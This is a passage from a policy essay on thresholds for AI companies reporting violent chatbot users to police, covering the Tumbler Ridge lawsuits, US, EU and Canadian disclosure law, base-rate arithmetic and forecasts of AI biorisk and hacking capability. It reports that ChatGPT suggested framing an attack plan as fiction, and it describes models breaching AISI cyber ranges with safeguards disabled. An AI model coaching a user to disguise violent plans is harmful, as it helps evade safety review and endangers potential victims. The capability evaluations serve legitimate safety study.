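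The revised test also stretches the word "imminent". The attack was eight months away when OpenAI closed the account, so it was not imminent in the sense of being near. Perhaps OpenAI's reviewers now use the word roughly as Justice Cory did in *Smith v. Jones*, for a threat convincing enough to create a sense of urgency. Or perhaps they would now infer from the same chats that an attack was near, and so be right about the person but wrong about the date. Either way, whether a case goes to the police depends on how convinced the reviewers are, which a user could not work out from the published test.

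Target, means and timing distinguish a plan from a wish, so reviewers who no longer require them need other evidence. OpenAI says some risks become visible only as a pattern across long conversations. It now assesses higher-risk cases with structured criteria, which it has not published.

Anthropic's wording contains no time condition. Its September 2026 privacy policy, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. For emergencies, Anthropic's report on government requests uses a narrower phrase, "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". Anthropic's users therefore know even less than OpenAI's about how imminent a threat must seem before someone reports it.

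### The lawsuits

Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI at the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school district sued in San Francisco on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists claims of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product. The defendants include Altman personally. The province is seeking damages, including the cost of a new school, and an injunction to prevent a repeat. It asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the killings.

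OpenAI asked the court on 18 November to dismiss 41 suits. It argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product, and that it had no duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, whose wife was killed, had relied on the duty that *Tarasoff* established for therapists. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the courts should not hold it to a psychotherapist's standard.

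The company's point that no message mentioned the school may matter even if the judge extends the therapists' rule. California narrowed that rule by statute after *Tarasoff*, so a therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. It is hard to call the people in an unnamed school reasonably identifiable, and the people who died were not shoppers at the mall that was named.

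The plaintiffs must also show that calling the police would have changed the outcome. In June 2025, eight months before the attack, the police would have received a teenager's chats about violence. They could have acted without an imminent threat, because Canadian law lets police ask a judge for a warrant to seize weapons from anyone whose possession of them is undesirable for safety, and it sets no time limit on the danger. A jury would have to decide, largely by conjecture, whether officers would have applied for a warrant and found the guns.

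If the judge does find a duty, it will probably depend on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, with no separate requirement that the threat be imminent. On 17 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear OpenAI's argument that the cases belong in British Columbia, where damages would probably be much lower. On 3 December she ordered OpenAI to make the chat logs public apart from narrow redactions, such as advice on making explosives, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

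### What the law permits and requires

That ruling also involved the main American statute on disclosure, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from revealing their contents. Congress added an exception for emergencies in 2001. A company could use it if it reasonably believed that an emergency involving "immediate danger of death or serious physical injury" required disclosure without delay. In 2002 Congress deleted "immediate" and replaced the reasonable belief with one held "in good faith". It kept "without delay", so the disclosure must still be urgent, but the danger may be further off. An attack planned for next month could qualify if the police needed to start looking for the suspect today.

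The exception, section 2702(b)(8) of title 18 of the US Code, permits a report but does not require one. It covers only disclosures to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so it does not cover disclosures to the RCMP. If the Act governs ChatGPT, the obvious lawful way to disclose the text of Van Rootselaar's chats was through an American agency such as the FBI.

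Nobody has settled whether the Act covers chatbots. OpenAI cited it as a reason to keep the logs sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied. If the Act doesn't apply, it does not stop a company from reporting any user, at any stage, to the police of any country. The company's own privacy policy would then be one of the few limits left.

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers a crime that "has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place". Because "likely" refers to probability and sets no date, the duty covers an attack that the company thinks likely next spring but may not cover a possible but improbable attack tonight.

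Lawyers can argue either way about whether a chatbot is a hosting service, since it stores what users type but mostly generates replies. If it is one, OpenAI cannot apply an imminence test to a threat in France or Germany. If Van Rootselaar had lived in either country, and two reviewers really thought her threat was credible, the company would probably have had to report her.

Canada's proposed *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) deals with the same situation in three places. Section 51 applies when a user expresses an intention to commit an act that "could cause death or serious bodily harm" to somebody. The chatbot must then "immediately interrupt" the exchange and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available, even if the intended act is a year away. The section does not require anyone else to be told of the threat.

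Section 52 requires companies to take any further measures that the government sets by regulation for the same situations. A future government could perhaps use it to make companies call the police, but the bill does not mention that. Section 58(1)(f) requires a company to describe in a digital safety plan the "criteria and processes, if any" that it uses to decide whether to notify the police, so a company may have none. The section concerns content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of a deadly or seriously harmful act. That threshold is much lower than an imminent and credible threat, but it determines only which criteria the company must disclose.

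| Rule | What sets it off | Time condition | Effect on a police report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 2702(b)(8) | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | The disclosure must be urgent; since 2002 the danger need not be "immediate" | Permits it |
| EU, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | None; a future crime must be "likely" | Requires it, if the chatbot is a hosting service |
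| Canada, section 51 (bill) | User expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure | None | None; the chatbot must direct the user to a crisis service |
| Canada, section 52 (bill) | The same | None | None yet; regulations might add one |
| Canada, section 58(1)(f) (bill) | Applies to every regulated chatbot | None | Makes the company's criteria public, if it has any |

The plan must also give the number of reports the company made, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The public version omits the circumstances and anything else about the reports that could prejudice an investigation.

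Section 51 might have done little at Tumbler Ridge, because a user who presents her plan as a story has not expressed an intention. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had suggested framing the plan as fiction.

The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons heritage committee has one day of public testimony left and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to howardalaw's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a post on a Canadian media policy blog. The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). The government has a majority in the Commons. The committee's hearings have centred on how far companies should build safety into the design of their services. Other disputes concern a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate content.

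British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants Ottawa to go further and change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes their systems encourage. The federal justice minister's office replied that the Code is already "technology-neutral". Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also thinks a change is unnecessary, arguing in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that existing offences together with Bill C-34 would give prosecutors adequate tools. The dispute concerns what a chatbot tells a dangerous user, and neither side's position would oblige a company to report that user to the police.

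### What happened to the people reported in 2026

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter but did not say what came of them, so the evidence on outcomes consists of a handful of cases that reached the press.

| Threat, as reported | Company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March: a Florida man says he will kill his ex-girlfriend "by the end of this month" | OpenAI | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
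| A farmer in Brazil writes about killing his son | OpenAI | 54 days in custody; his lawyer denies his guilt |
| 11 August: a man in San Antonio asks about shooting at a nearby elementary school | Anthropic's chatbot; the FBI alerted police | Arrest on a felony charge |
| 14 August: a San Francisco user threatens Anthropic's chief executive and says he has bought a rifle | Anthropic | No arrest or charge |
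| 26 September: a Florida woman writes that she will "shoot up" the sheriff's office | Anthropic | Felony charge |
| 24 November: a South Korean man threatens to blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Anthropic | Home searched, no explosives, charges under review |

The first case is the best evidence that a referral can find a dangerous person. Darren Zhou, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she refused to come back, according to Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and sheriff's deputies visited the woman, who had left him because he was jealous and controlling. She showed them threatening messages he had sent after she blocked his number.

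Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* reports that his lawyer said he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT that he did. Nobody can know whether he would have killed the woman, but she was real and he was already stalking her. The deputies established this from her phone, which OpenAI could not see.

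The case also shows how long a report can take to reach local police. Zhou had set himself an end-of-March deadline, and federal agents gave his records to the sheriff's office in May. If he had meant what he wrote, the sheriff's office would have received them at least a month after the murder. Press accounts do not give the date when OpenAI told the FBI, so they don't show who was slow.

The South Korean report took eight days. Anthropic contacted the FBI, which passed the threat to South Korea's National Police Agency, and officers there traced the man through his IP address, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). They searched his flat on 2 December while a tactical unit stood by. He told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke because he disliked its answers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told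 Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* reports that Anthropic has not explained which criteria it applied. In two of these cases the company was reporting a threat against itself or its own chief executive, so the people judging how serious the threat was had a personal interest in the answer.

Delays of this length are a reason not to adopt a strict imminence rule for referrals. If a reviewer must wait until an attack is hours or days away, and the police visit comes four days, eight days or several weeks after the report, the police will often arrive too late. A company could send urgent cases directly to the local force, and O'Leary promised Canada direct points of contact for that purpose, but such contacts shorten the delay only in countries that have them.

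Prosecutors in the Florida cases charged people for the writing itself. The state makes it a felony to send or post a written threat to kill or to carry out a mass shooting "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A diary typed into Claude may meet that condition, unlike one kept in a drawer, because Anthropic's staff can read it. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*, a human reviewer judged the woman's statement a credible threat before Anthropic reported it. A review meant to protect the public may therefore have supplied the reader the offence requires.

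### Reasons to report sooner

The police can find out things a company doesn't know, such as whether a user has guns, whether neighbours have called them before and whether the person he writes about is real and frightened. Two weak signs held by different parties may amount to a strong one, as they did with Zhou, but only if someone combines them. This is a reason to set the threshold for a referral well below the threshold for an arrest.

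Closing an account without reporting its owner is an awkward compromise. OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account because of her chats. This alerted her but no one else, and she carried on with another account. When a company closes an account over violence, it could decide then, while it still has the full record, whether to report the user to the police. Most closures would not lead to a report, because people break the rules on violent content in many harmless ways.

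Some cases would still be too worrying to ignore but too vague to report to the police. One proposal is for companies to send these cases to a tipline staffed by threat assessment experts, who could consult a clinician, contact the family or a school, or refer the case to the police. Because they would see cases from several companies, the experts could notice when a user banned by OpenAI moved to Claude. They would also learn over time which cases were false alarms, which reviewers at a single company seldom find out.

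In the United States, the proposal may conflict with the Stored Communications Act, whose emergency exception covers disclosures to government bodies. If the Act applies to chatbots, a company could not use that exception to send a user's messages to a private tipline. The tipline would have to belong to a government, or users would have to consent in advance, presumably by accepting terms of service that few people read.

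Companies can also warn people other than the police. OpenAI is introducing notices to parents when it suspends a teenager's account over violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026). Corley said Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a minor with mental health problems. If the feature had existed in June 2025 and a parent had linked an account to hers, OpenAI could have notified that parent without first deciding that an attack was imminent.

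### Objections and replies

Opponents of a lower threshold worry first about surveillance. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, including violent thoughts that horrify them and that they will never act on. If they learn that a stranger may forward such thoughts to the police, some will stop writing them down, including a few who might have taken a chatbot's advice to see a doctor. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's compatibility with the constitution, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights that the bill as a whole may affect.

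OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations and have people read the flagged ones, whatever threshold they use for referring a user to the police. Lowering that threshold would not increase the scanning unless the companies also widened the search. But more users would have their words passed to the police, which is a greater intrusion than the companies' own review. A tipline that can close a case without creating a police record would partly address this objection.

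Over-reporting is harder to answer. Attackers are so rare that even if companies lower the threshold carefully, most of the additional people they report will be harmless. Companies also have legal incentives to over-report. OpenAI faces dozens of suits over one attacker it did not report, while the Stored Communications Act gives a company a complete defence if it relied in good faith on the emergency exception, so a cautious lawyer would advise reporting any doubtful case.

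Mandatory reporting can make urgent cases hard to find. American law requires companies to report child abuse images to a national clearinghouse, which received more than 20 million reports in 2024. Researchers at Stanford found that year that police struggled to pick out the urgent ones. Threats typed to a chatbot are harder to assess than these images, because software can match a known image and possessing it is itself a crime, while a violent message may be a confession, a joke or part of a novel.

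Publishing the results of reports to the police would help control over-reporting. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months. Bill C-34 would require every regulated chatbot company to count its reports to the police. Neither the bill's list nor OpenAI's quarterly figure includes what the police found, which would show whether a threshold was too low.

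Reviewers and police also lack context, and part of this problem is avoidable. The deputy who read Zhou's file and the investigators in the Brazilian case saw only the user's messages. The deputy concluded that the messages showed "rehearsal and planning", which may well have been right, but a reader cannot tell whether a user raised a subject or followed the chatbot's lead without seeing the chatbot's replies.

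Companies have a reason to leave the chatbot's replies out of a referral, since ChatGPT's replies are now evidence against OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge suits. A rule that every referral must include the surrounding exchange would take little effort to follow. But it would expose more of the user's private life to the police, so it suits a small number of serious referrals better than a large number of doubtful ones.

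None of these objections shows that imminence is the right test for a referral. Most of them concern who receives the report, how much it contains and what the recipient may do with it. The objections are stronger against compulsory reporting. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies only once a company becomes aware of something suspicious, and the Act does not oblige it to look. Bill C-34 does not require companies to search for content either. If companies must report only what they know about, they have an incentive to review fewer chats, since this could reduce their obligations.

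A legislature could close that gap by requiring companies to monitor every conversation, but that would mandate the surveillance that critics fear. In the United States, it could also make the companies agents of the state, which would let defendants argue that the police obtained the chats through an unconstitutional search.

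## How reliable early warnings are

OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" combines two judgements, and a threat can be one without being the other. A threat is credible if there is enough evidence of intent and means to take it seriously, whenever it might happen. Imminence concerns only how soon it might happen. People get both judgements wrong, and researchers have measured some of the errors in assessments of people who may turn violent and of AI models that may become dangerous.

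### Credibility and nearness

| | Harm expected within days or weeks | Harm months away, or undated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Zhou names a deadline, and his former girlfriend has his threatening messages | Jones has prepared his basement for a killing that may be months away |
| Weak evidence | A drunk man types that he will kill his brother tonight | A teenager writes that everyone at school will be sorry one day |

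A company that applied OpenAI's phrase literally would report Zhou but not Jones, even though Jones had prepared more thoroughly. If it looked only at dates, it would report the drunk man as readily as Zhou.

The developer's model usually involves no intent to assess, because nobody has threatened anything. A warning about it is credible if tests show that the model gives real help with an attack and there is reason to think someone would obtain it and use it. The rival state's means are partly visible in its chip purchases, data centres and hiring, but its intent is mostly guesswork, since a state that wants a powerful system for its economy would buy the same chips.

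A threat's wording is weak evidence of its credibility. Frederick Calhoun, a historian who studied two centuries of threats against US federal judges, distinguished "hunters", who attack and seldom threaten, from "howlers", who threaten and seldom attack. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), written for the FBI, likewise concludes that direct threats do not correlate with later targeted violence. A graphic message may therefore deserve less attention than a plain one that mentions an ammunition delivery.

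### Why most flagged users are harmless

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 50 of them will carry out an attack in the coming year. Software flags 80% of the future attackers and only 1 in 100,000 of the other users. These figures are invented, though 50 is not absurd, since the FBI counted 30 active shootings in the United States in 2017, then its highest annual count.

The software flags 40 attackers and about 5,000 harmless people, so the chance that a flagged user is an attacker is about 1 in 126. The flag is a very strong signal, but it starts from a tiny probability:

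```
odds after flag = odds before × (share of attackers flagged ÷ share of others flagged)
                = 1/10,000,000 × (0.8 ÷ 0.00001)
                = 1/125
```

Further checks work the same way. Suppose company staff read the flagged chats, continue to flag 90% of the attackers and clear 95% of the harmless users. The police then look for outside evidence, such as a recent gun purchase or a frightened former partner, and find some for 80% of the remaining attackers and 5% of the remaining harmless users.

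| Stage | Attackers remaining | Harmless users remaining | Chance that a remaining user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | about 500 million | 1 in 10 million |
| After the software | 40 | 5,000 | 1 in 126 |
| After staff review | 36 | 250 | 1 in 8 |
| After the police check | 29 | 12 or 13 | 7 in 10 |

Every check also misses some attackers. By the last row, the system has missed 21 of the 50, including ten that the software never flagged.

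Catching more attackers would barely improve the warnings. If the software caught all 50, the chance that a flagged user is an attacker would rise only to about 1 in 101. If it still caught 40 but flagged a tenth as many harmless users, that chance would be better than 1 in 14. A company that wants reliable warnings should therefore concentrate on recognising fiction, jokes and venting.

The table assumes that each check adds new information. But staff who read the same chat as the software may make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist who writes a convincing murderer. If they do, their review will clear far fewer than 95% of the harmless users. The police check is more independent because it draws on evidence from outside the chat. In Zhou's case, the decisive evidence was on his former girlfriend's phone.

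The share of warnings that are true also depends on which harm the company wants to prevent. If 5,000 users rather than 50 were going to commit some kind of serious violence, and the software detected them equally well, it would flag 4,000 of them along with the same 5,000 harmless people. Nearly half of the warnings would be true. Because stalking and domestic violence are more common than mass shootings, warnings about them can be much more reliable.

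One person working full time could read the 5,000 flagged chats in about five months, at ten minutes each. Sending police to 5,000 homes would be a far heavier burden, and they would visit 125 harmless people for each attacker. The same warning can therefore be strong enough to justify a closer look but far too weak to justify a police visit. Where the threshold for a visit lies depends on how a rule weighs probability against severity.

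### How long attackers plan

Most of the evidence on what happens before an attack comes from shootings in the United States. Silver and colleagues read police files on 63 active shooters, people who opened fire in a public place between 2000 and 2013. They defined planning as everything from deciding to attack through working out how to reach the victims, and preparing as getting the means, such as guns and ammunition.

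The researchers could tell how long planning had lasted for only 34 of the 63 shooters. For 26 of these (77%), it had lasted a week or longer. Preparation was usually shorter, lasting a week or longer for 21 shooters (46% of those whose preparation the researchers could date). Twenty-two of the 63 already had a gun and apparently had not got it for the attack, so watching for suspicious purchases would have missed them.

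Four of the shooters planned and prepared their attacks in under 24 hours. But acquaintances had already noticed worrying behaviour in all four, and three had an identifiable grievance.

The date of an attack often depends on an event the attacker does not control. At least 22 of the 50 shooters with an identifiable grievance had a related setback, such as a romantic rejection, a lost job or a defeat in court, generally close to the time of the shooting. Silver and colleagues think these events sped up attackers who were already heading towards violence. If they are right, a reviewer reading such a person's chats in March cannot tell that he will attack in June, because he may not know it himself.

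These figures probably overstate how long the average attacker plans. The researchers left out shootings that grew out of a fight and kept only cases with detailed police files. The cases they kept had more deaths per attack than the ones they left out, and more attacks on schools and places of worship.

### What attackers reveal

Of the 63 shooters, 35 had revealed to someone that they intended to commit violence, which threat assessors call leakage. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 leaked their intent, compared with 28 of the 55 adults. The leaks were often vague or suggested the wrong victims. One man told a petrol station clerk about killing "a family". Forty of the shooters had a particular target, but only 16 of them had leaked an intention to harm that target. The Tumbler Ridge case seems to fit this pattern, since the killer reportedly wrote about a shopping mall but attacked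 a school.

People who heard such remarks did very little, and none of them reported the remarks to the police. In 26 cases somebody had told the police about other worrying behaviour, and the attack happened anyway. These cases don't show that reports are useless, because the FBI's sample contains only completed attacks and so excludes any shooting that police stopped because of a report.

In 2021 the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center published an analysis of 67 plots against American schools that were disrupted between 2006 and 2018. The center concluded that fellow students were best placed to notice and report a plot. It also warned that removing a student from school does not remove the danger. The same is true of closing a chatbot account.

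Many of the plots were tied to specific dates, often in April, the month of the 1999 Columbine school shooting. A student who decides in October to attack on the Columbine anniversary has a credible plan with an exact date six months away. Under an imminence rule that requires the harm to be near in time, this plan would not warrant action until spring.

Other Secret Service studies also found that warning signs are common. An earlier one, conducted with the Department of Education, examined 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. In about four-fifths of them, at least one other person had known of the attacker's idea or plan. A 2023 report covered 173 attacks in public places between 2016 and 2020. About three-quarters of those attackers had worried people around them beforehand.

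All these studies start with attackers or plotters and work backwards. They measure how often attackers show warning signs, but a reviewer needs to know how often people who show those signs go on to attack. Silver and colleagues had no comparison group for most of the behaviours, and they caution against using them to predict violence. Depression, money trouble and quarrels at work were common among the shooters, but they are also common among people who never hurt anyone.

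Chatbots may let outsiders see more of an attacker's planning in advance. Silver and colleagues dated some of the planning from journals and computer files that probably nobody else could have seen before the shooting. A chat log can contain the same kind of material, and the company can read it while the attack can still be prevented. But the police files recorded no leaks by 28 of the 63 shooters, and some attackers will never discuss their plans with a chatbot. The 80% detection rate in the invented example is therefore probably optimistic.

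### A window of days or weeks

If a company reported only attacks that it expected within seven days, at least 26 of the 34 shooters with a known planning time would have fallen outside that window when they began to plan. They would have entered it only in the week before they attacked, too late for a police response that took eight days, as in the South Korean case.

A window of several weeks would leave enough time in more cases, but the reviewer would still have to estimate a date. The setbacks before many shootings suggest that there may be no date to estimate until a few days before the attack. Signs that a person is moving towards violence are more useful, such as getting a weapon, looking up a building's entrances, or starting to blame a whole school for what one classmate did. Silver and colleagues treat a grievance that widens in this way as a reason for greater concern, and software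 could look for it across months of conversation.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Any one chatbot user is very unlikely to be an attacker, but a developer has only one new model to examine and can test it repeatedly. The hard part with models is predicting when they will develop a dangerous ability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory problems.

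The respondents did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so when the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The condition that the experts thought would raise the risk fivefold was therefore met within months of the survey. A government relying on their timetable would have planned for a risk of 0.3% when, by the experts' own reasoning, it was already 1.5%.

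Anyone can verify that the forecast about the test was wrong by at least five years, but the 1.5% figure is much harder to check. An event with a 1.5% yearly chance happens about once in 67 years, and one with a 0.3% chance about once in 333, so after decades without an epidemic we still could not tell which figure was better.

The forecasters had another result to predict from a later randomised trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in 2025. In the trial, 153 beginners tried to carry out laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome, although the AI group did somewhat better on several individual steps.

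Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with those results. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also said that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

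A model matched expert virologists on a test years before the forecasters in the survey expected it, but in the trial, models of that time gave beginners little help at the laboratory bench. A developer that relied on the forecast would have been unprepared for the score, but treating the score as proof of danger would have been an overreaction to those models. The trial is now weak evidence of safety, because the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those the beginners used.

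### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company's network. No publicly released model finished it until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model.

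AISI also estimates how fast these abilities grow. Like METR, it measures the length of task that a model can complete, but it uses hacking tasks and a success rate of 80%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the November rate and almost sixfold at the February rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster projection too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

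AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every attempt it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

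The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a standard Windows protection was disabled. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI's prediction was about the network it had meant to build, so part of the prediction's error may come from the router mistake rather than from faster progress.

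But the router cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. AISI also thinks its results understate what the Astra models can do, since they might perform better with better tools, a larger budget or human guidance. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

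### A warning time that people can measure

Forecasts of new abilities have been poor, but the spread of an existing ability is easier to predict. The most capable models are usually closed, meaning users reach them through the developer, which can refuse dangerous requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

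When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders can therefore expect roughly four to seven months before criminals can download something similar. Haigh used the lower part of this range, four to six months, to estimate that open models will probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. This gives banks and hospitals a time frame for planning without having to predict the next closed model.

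The estimate could still be wrong. AISI cautioned that the measured gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If the gap keeps shrinking, so will the warning time, and an organisation that needs a year to replace its old systems is already late. If someone stole a closed model, there would be no warning time at all.

### Estimates about a rival state

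A state that expects its rival to finish a dangerous system in two years faces these forecasting problems with less evidence, since it cannot test the system. Intelligence agencies have a mixed record on similar questions. On 20 September 1949 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

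The CIA was wrong about timing in 1949, and the agencies were wrong in 2002 about whether the danger existed. Either kind of error could lead the state to a bad decision. If the rival finishes in month 12 instead of month 24, an export ban that takes 18 months to work will be too late. If there is no dangerous system, the ban will harm the state's own chip makers for nothing. A range of dates, with a probability that the project succeeds at all, would be more useful to the state than a single estimate of two years.

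### Acting on thin evidence or acting too late

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can improve so quickly that governments have to decide whether to act before much scientific evidence exists. If they act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for conclusive evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

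OpenAI acted early on Astra in August 2026, and later tests, including AISI's in December, supported its concern. But one correct warning is little evidence of how often such caution is justified. Estimating that would require developers to publish the cases in which they tightened controls and later found that the model was harmless.

The report describes two ways of easing the dilemma. Companies and governments can agree in advance which measures will follow from which findings, so that new evidence leads to action without further debate. Governments can also require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. A lack of evidence then delays the developer instead of exposing the public to risk, so developers have a reason to produce evidence quickly. However, some harmless models will be late because nobody can yet prove them safe.

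Some researchers object to making regulation conditional on evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof can postpone action indefinitely, as it did when tobacco companies kept calling for more research. They want regulation to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document models and report incidents. Those who favour waiting can reply that early rules are hard to repeal and that past predictions about AI have been wrong in both directions. That argument is weaker against reporting duties, which cost little and would help settle the dispute.

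The value of waiting depends on how much one can learn by waiting. A developer can learn a lot from a few weeks of tests, but a state watching a secret project may wait a year, learn little, and have a year less to act.

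## Waiting until the last effective moment

Under the last-opportunity test, anyone who foresees a harm should wait until further delay would remove the last effective chance to prevent it, and may then intervene. How far ahead of the harm they may act therefore depends on how long the intervention takes, and can range from minutes to years.

### The formula

Call the threat horizon H, the response time R and a safety margin M. The test permits an intervention when the time left is no longer than the response time plus the margin:

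```
act when:      H ≤ R + M
latest start = expected date of harm − R − M
```

The margin covers errors in the other two numbers and the time people need to reach a decision.

Suppose a chatbot company reads a message at 2 p.m. in which a user says he plans to break into a hospital's computers at 8 p.m. with the chatbot's help. Blocking his account takes five minutes, and the company wants a margin of 55 minutes in case he starts early, so it must begin by 7 p.m. That leaves five hours to read his earlier chats and find out whether the plan is real or part of a novel he is writing.

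Suppose a government expects that in 30 months anyone will be able to download an AI model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus. Building a factory that can quickly produce new vaccines takes a year. To leave a six-month margin, the government must start building by month 12.

| | Blocking an account | Building vaccine capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Threat horizon (H) | 6 hours | 30 months |
| Response time (R) | 5 minutes | 12 months |
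| Margin (M) | 55 minutes | 6 months |
| Latest start | 5 hours from now | 12 months from now |

If new tests in month 8 show that the model will arrive in month 20 instead, the government has already missed its deadline, which has moved to month 2. But if it starts building at once, the factory will open in month 20, just in time, because the margin made up for the error in the forecast.

A government that is unsure when the harm will begin can calculate the margin it needs. Suppose it thinks the harm is equally likely to begin at any time from month 18 to month 42, which still gives an average of month 30. If it starts work on the factory in month 12, the factory has a 75% chance of opening before the harm begins. For a 95% chance, it must start soon after month 7, almost 11 months earlier than if it were certain of month 30.

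Whether the extra safety is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Building a vaccine factory that turns out to be unneeded wastes money, though the factory can make other vaccines. An unneeded air strike kills people, and a state that leaves a generous margin before a military deadline attacks earlier than it has to.

The formula also requires a date, which many chatbot users who describe violence never give. A cautious company would assume the earliest plausible date, which could be tonight. Every measure that takes longer than a few hours would then pass the test immediately, however weak the evidence. The test therefore works only alongside a separate requirement that the threat be credible. With that requirement, it gives a sensible answer in the case of Jones, who had prepared his basement for a killing. Nobody could tell when he would act, and police would need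 days to investigate, so his psychiatrist had no reason to wait.

### A deadline for each measure

The last effective moment for a measure depends on how long the measure takes. If the rival state will finish its system in month 24, an export ban that takes 18 months must begin by month 6. If a treaty with inspections would take 12 months to negotiate, the threatened state would have to open talks by month 12. If a military strike would take one month to prepare, the threatened state could postpone the decision to bomb until month 23.

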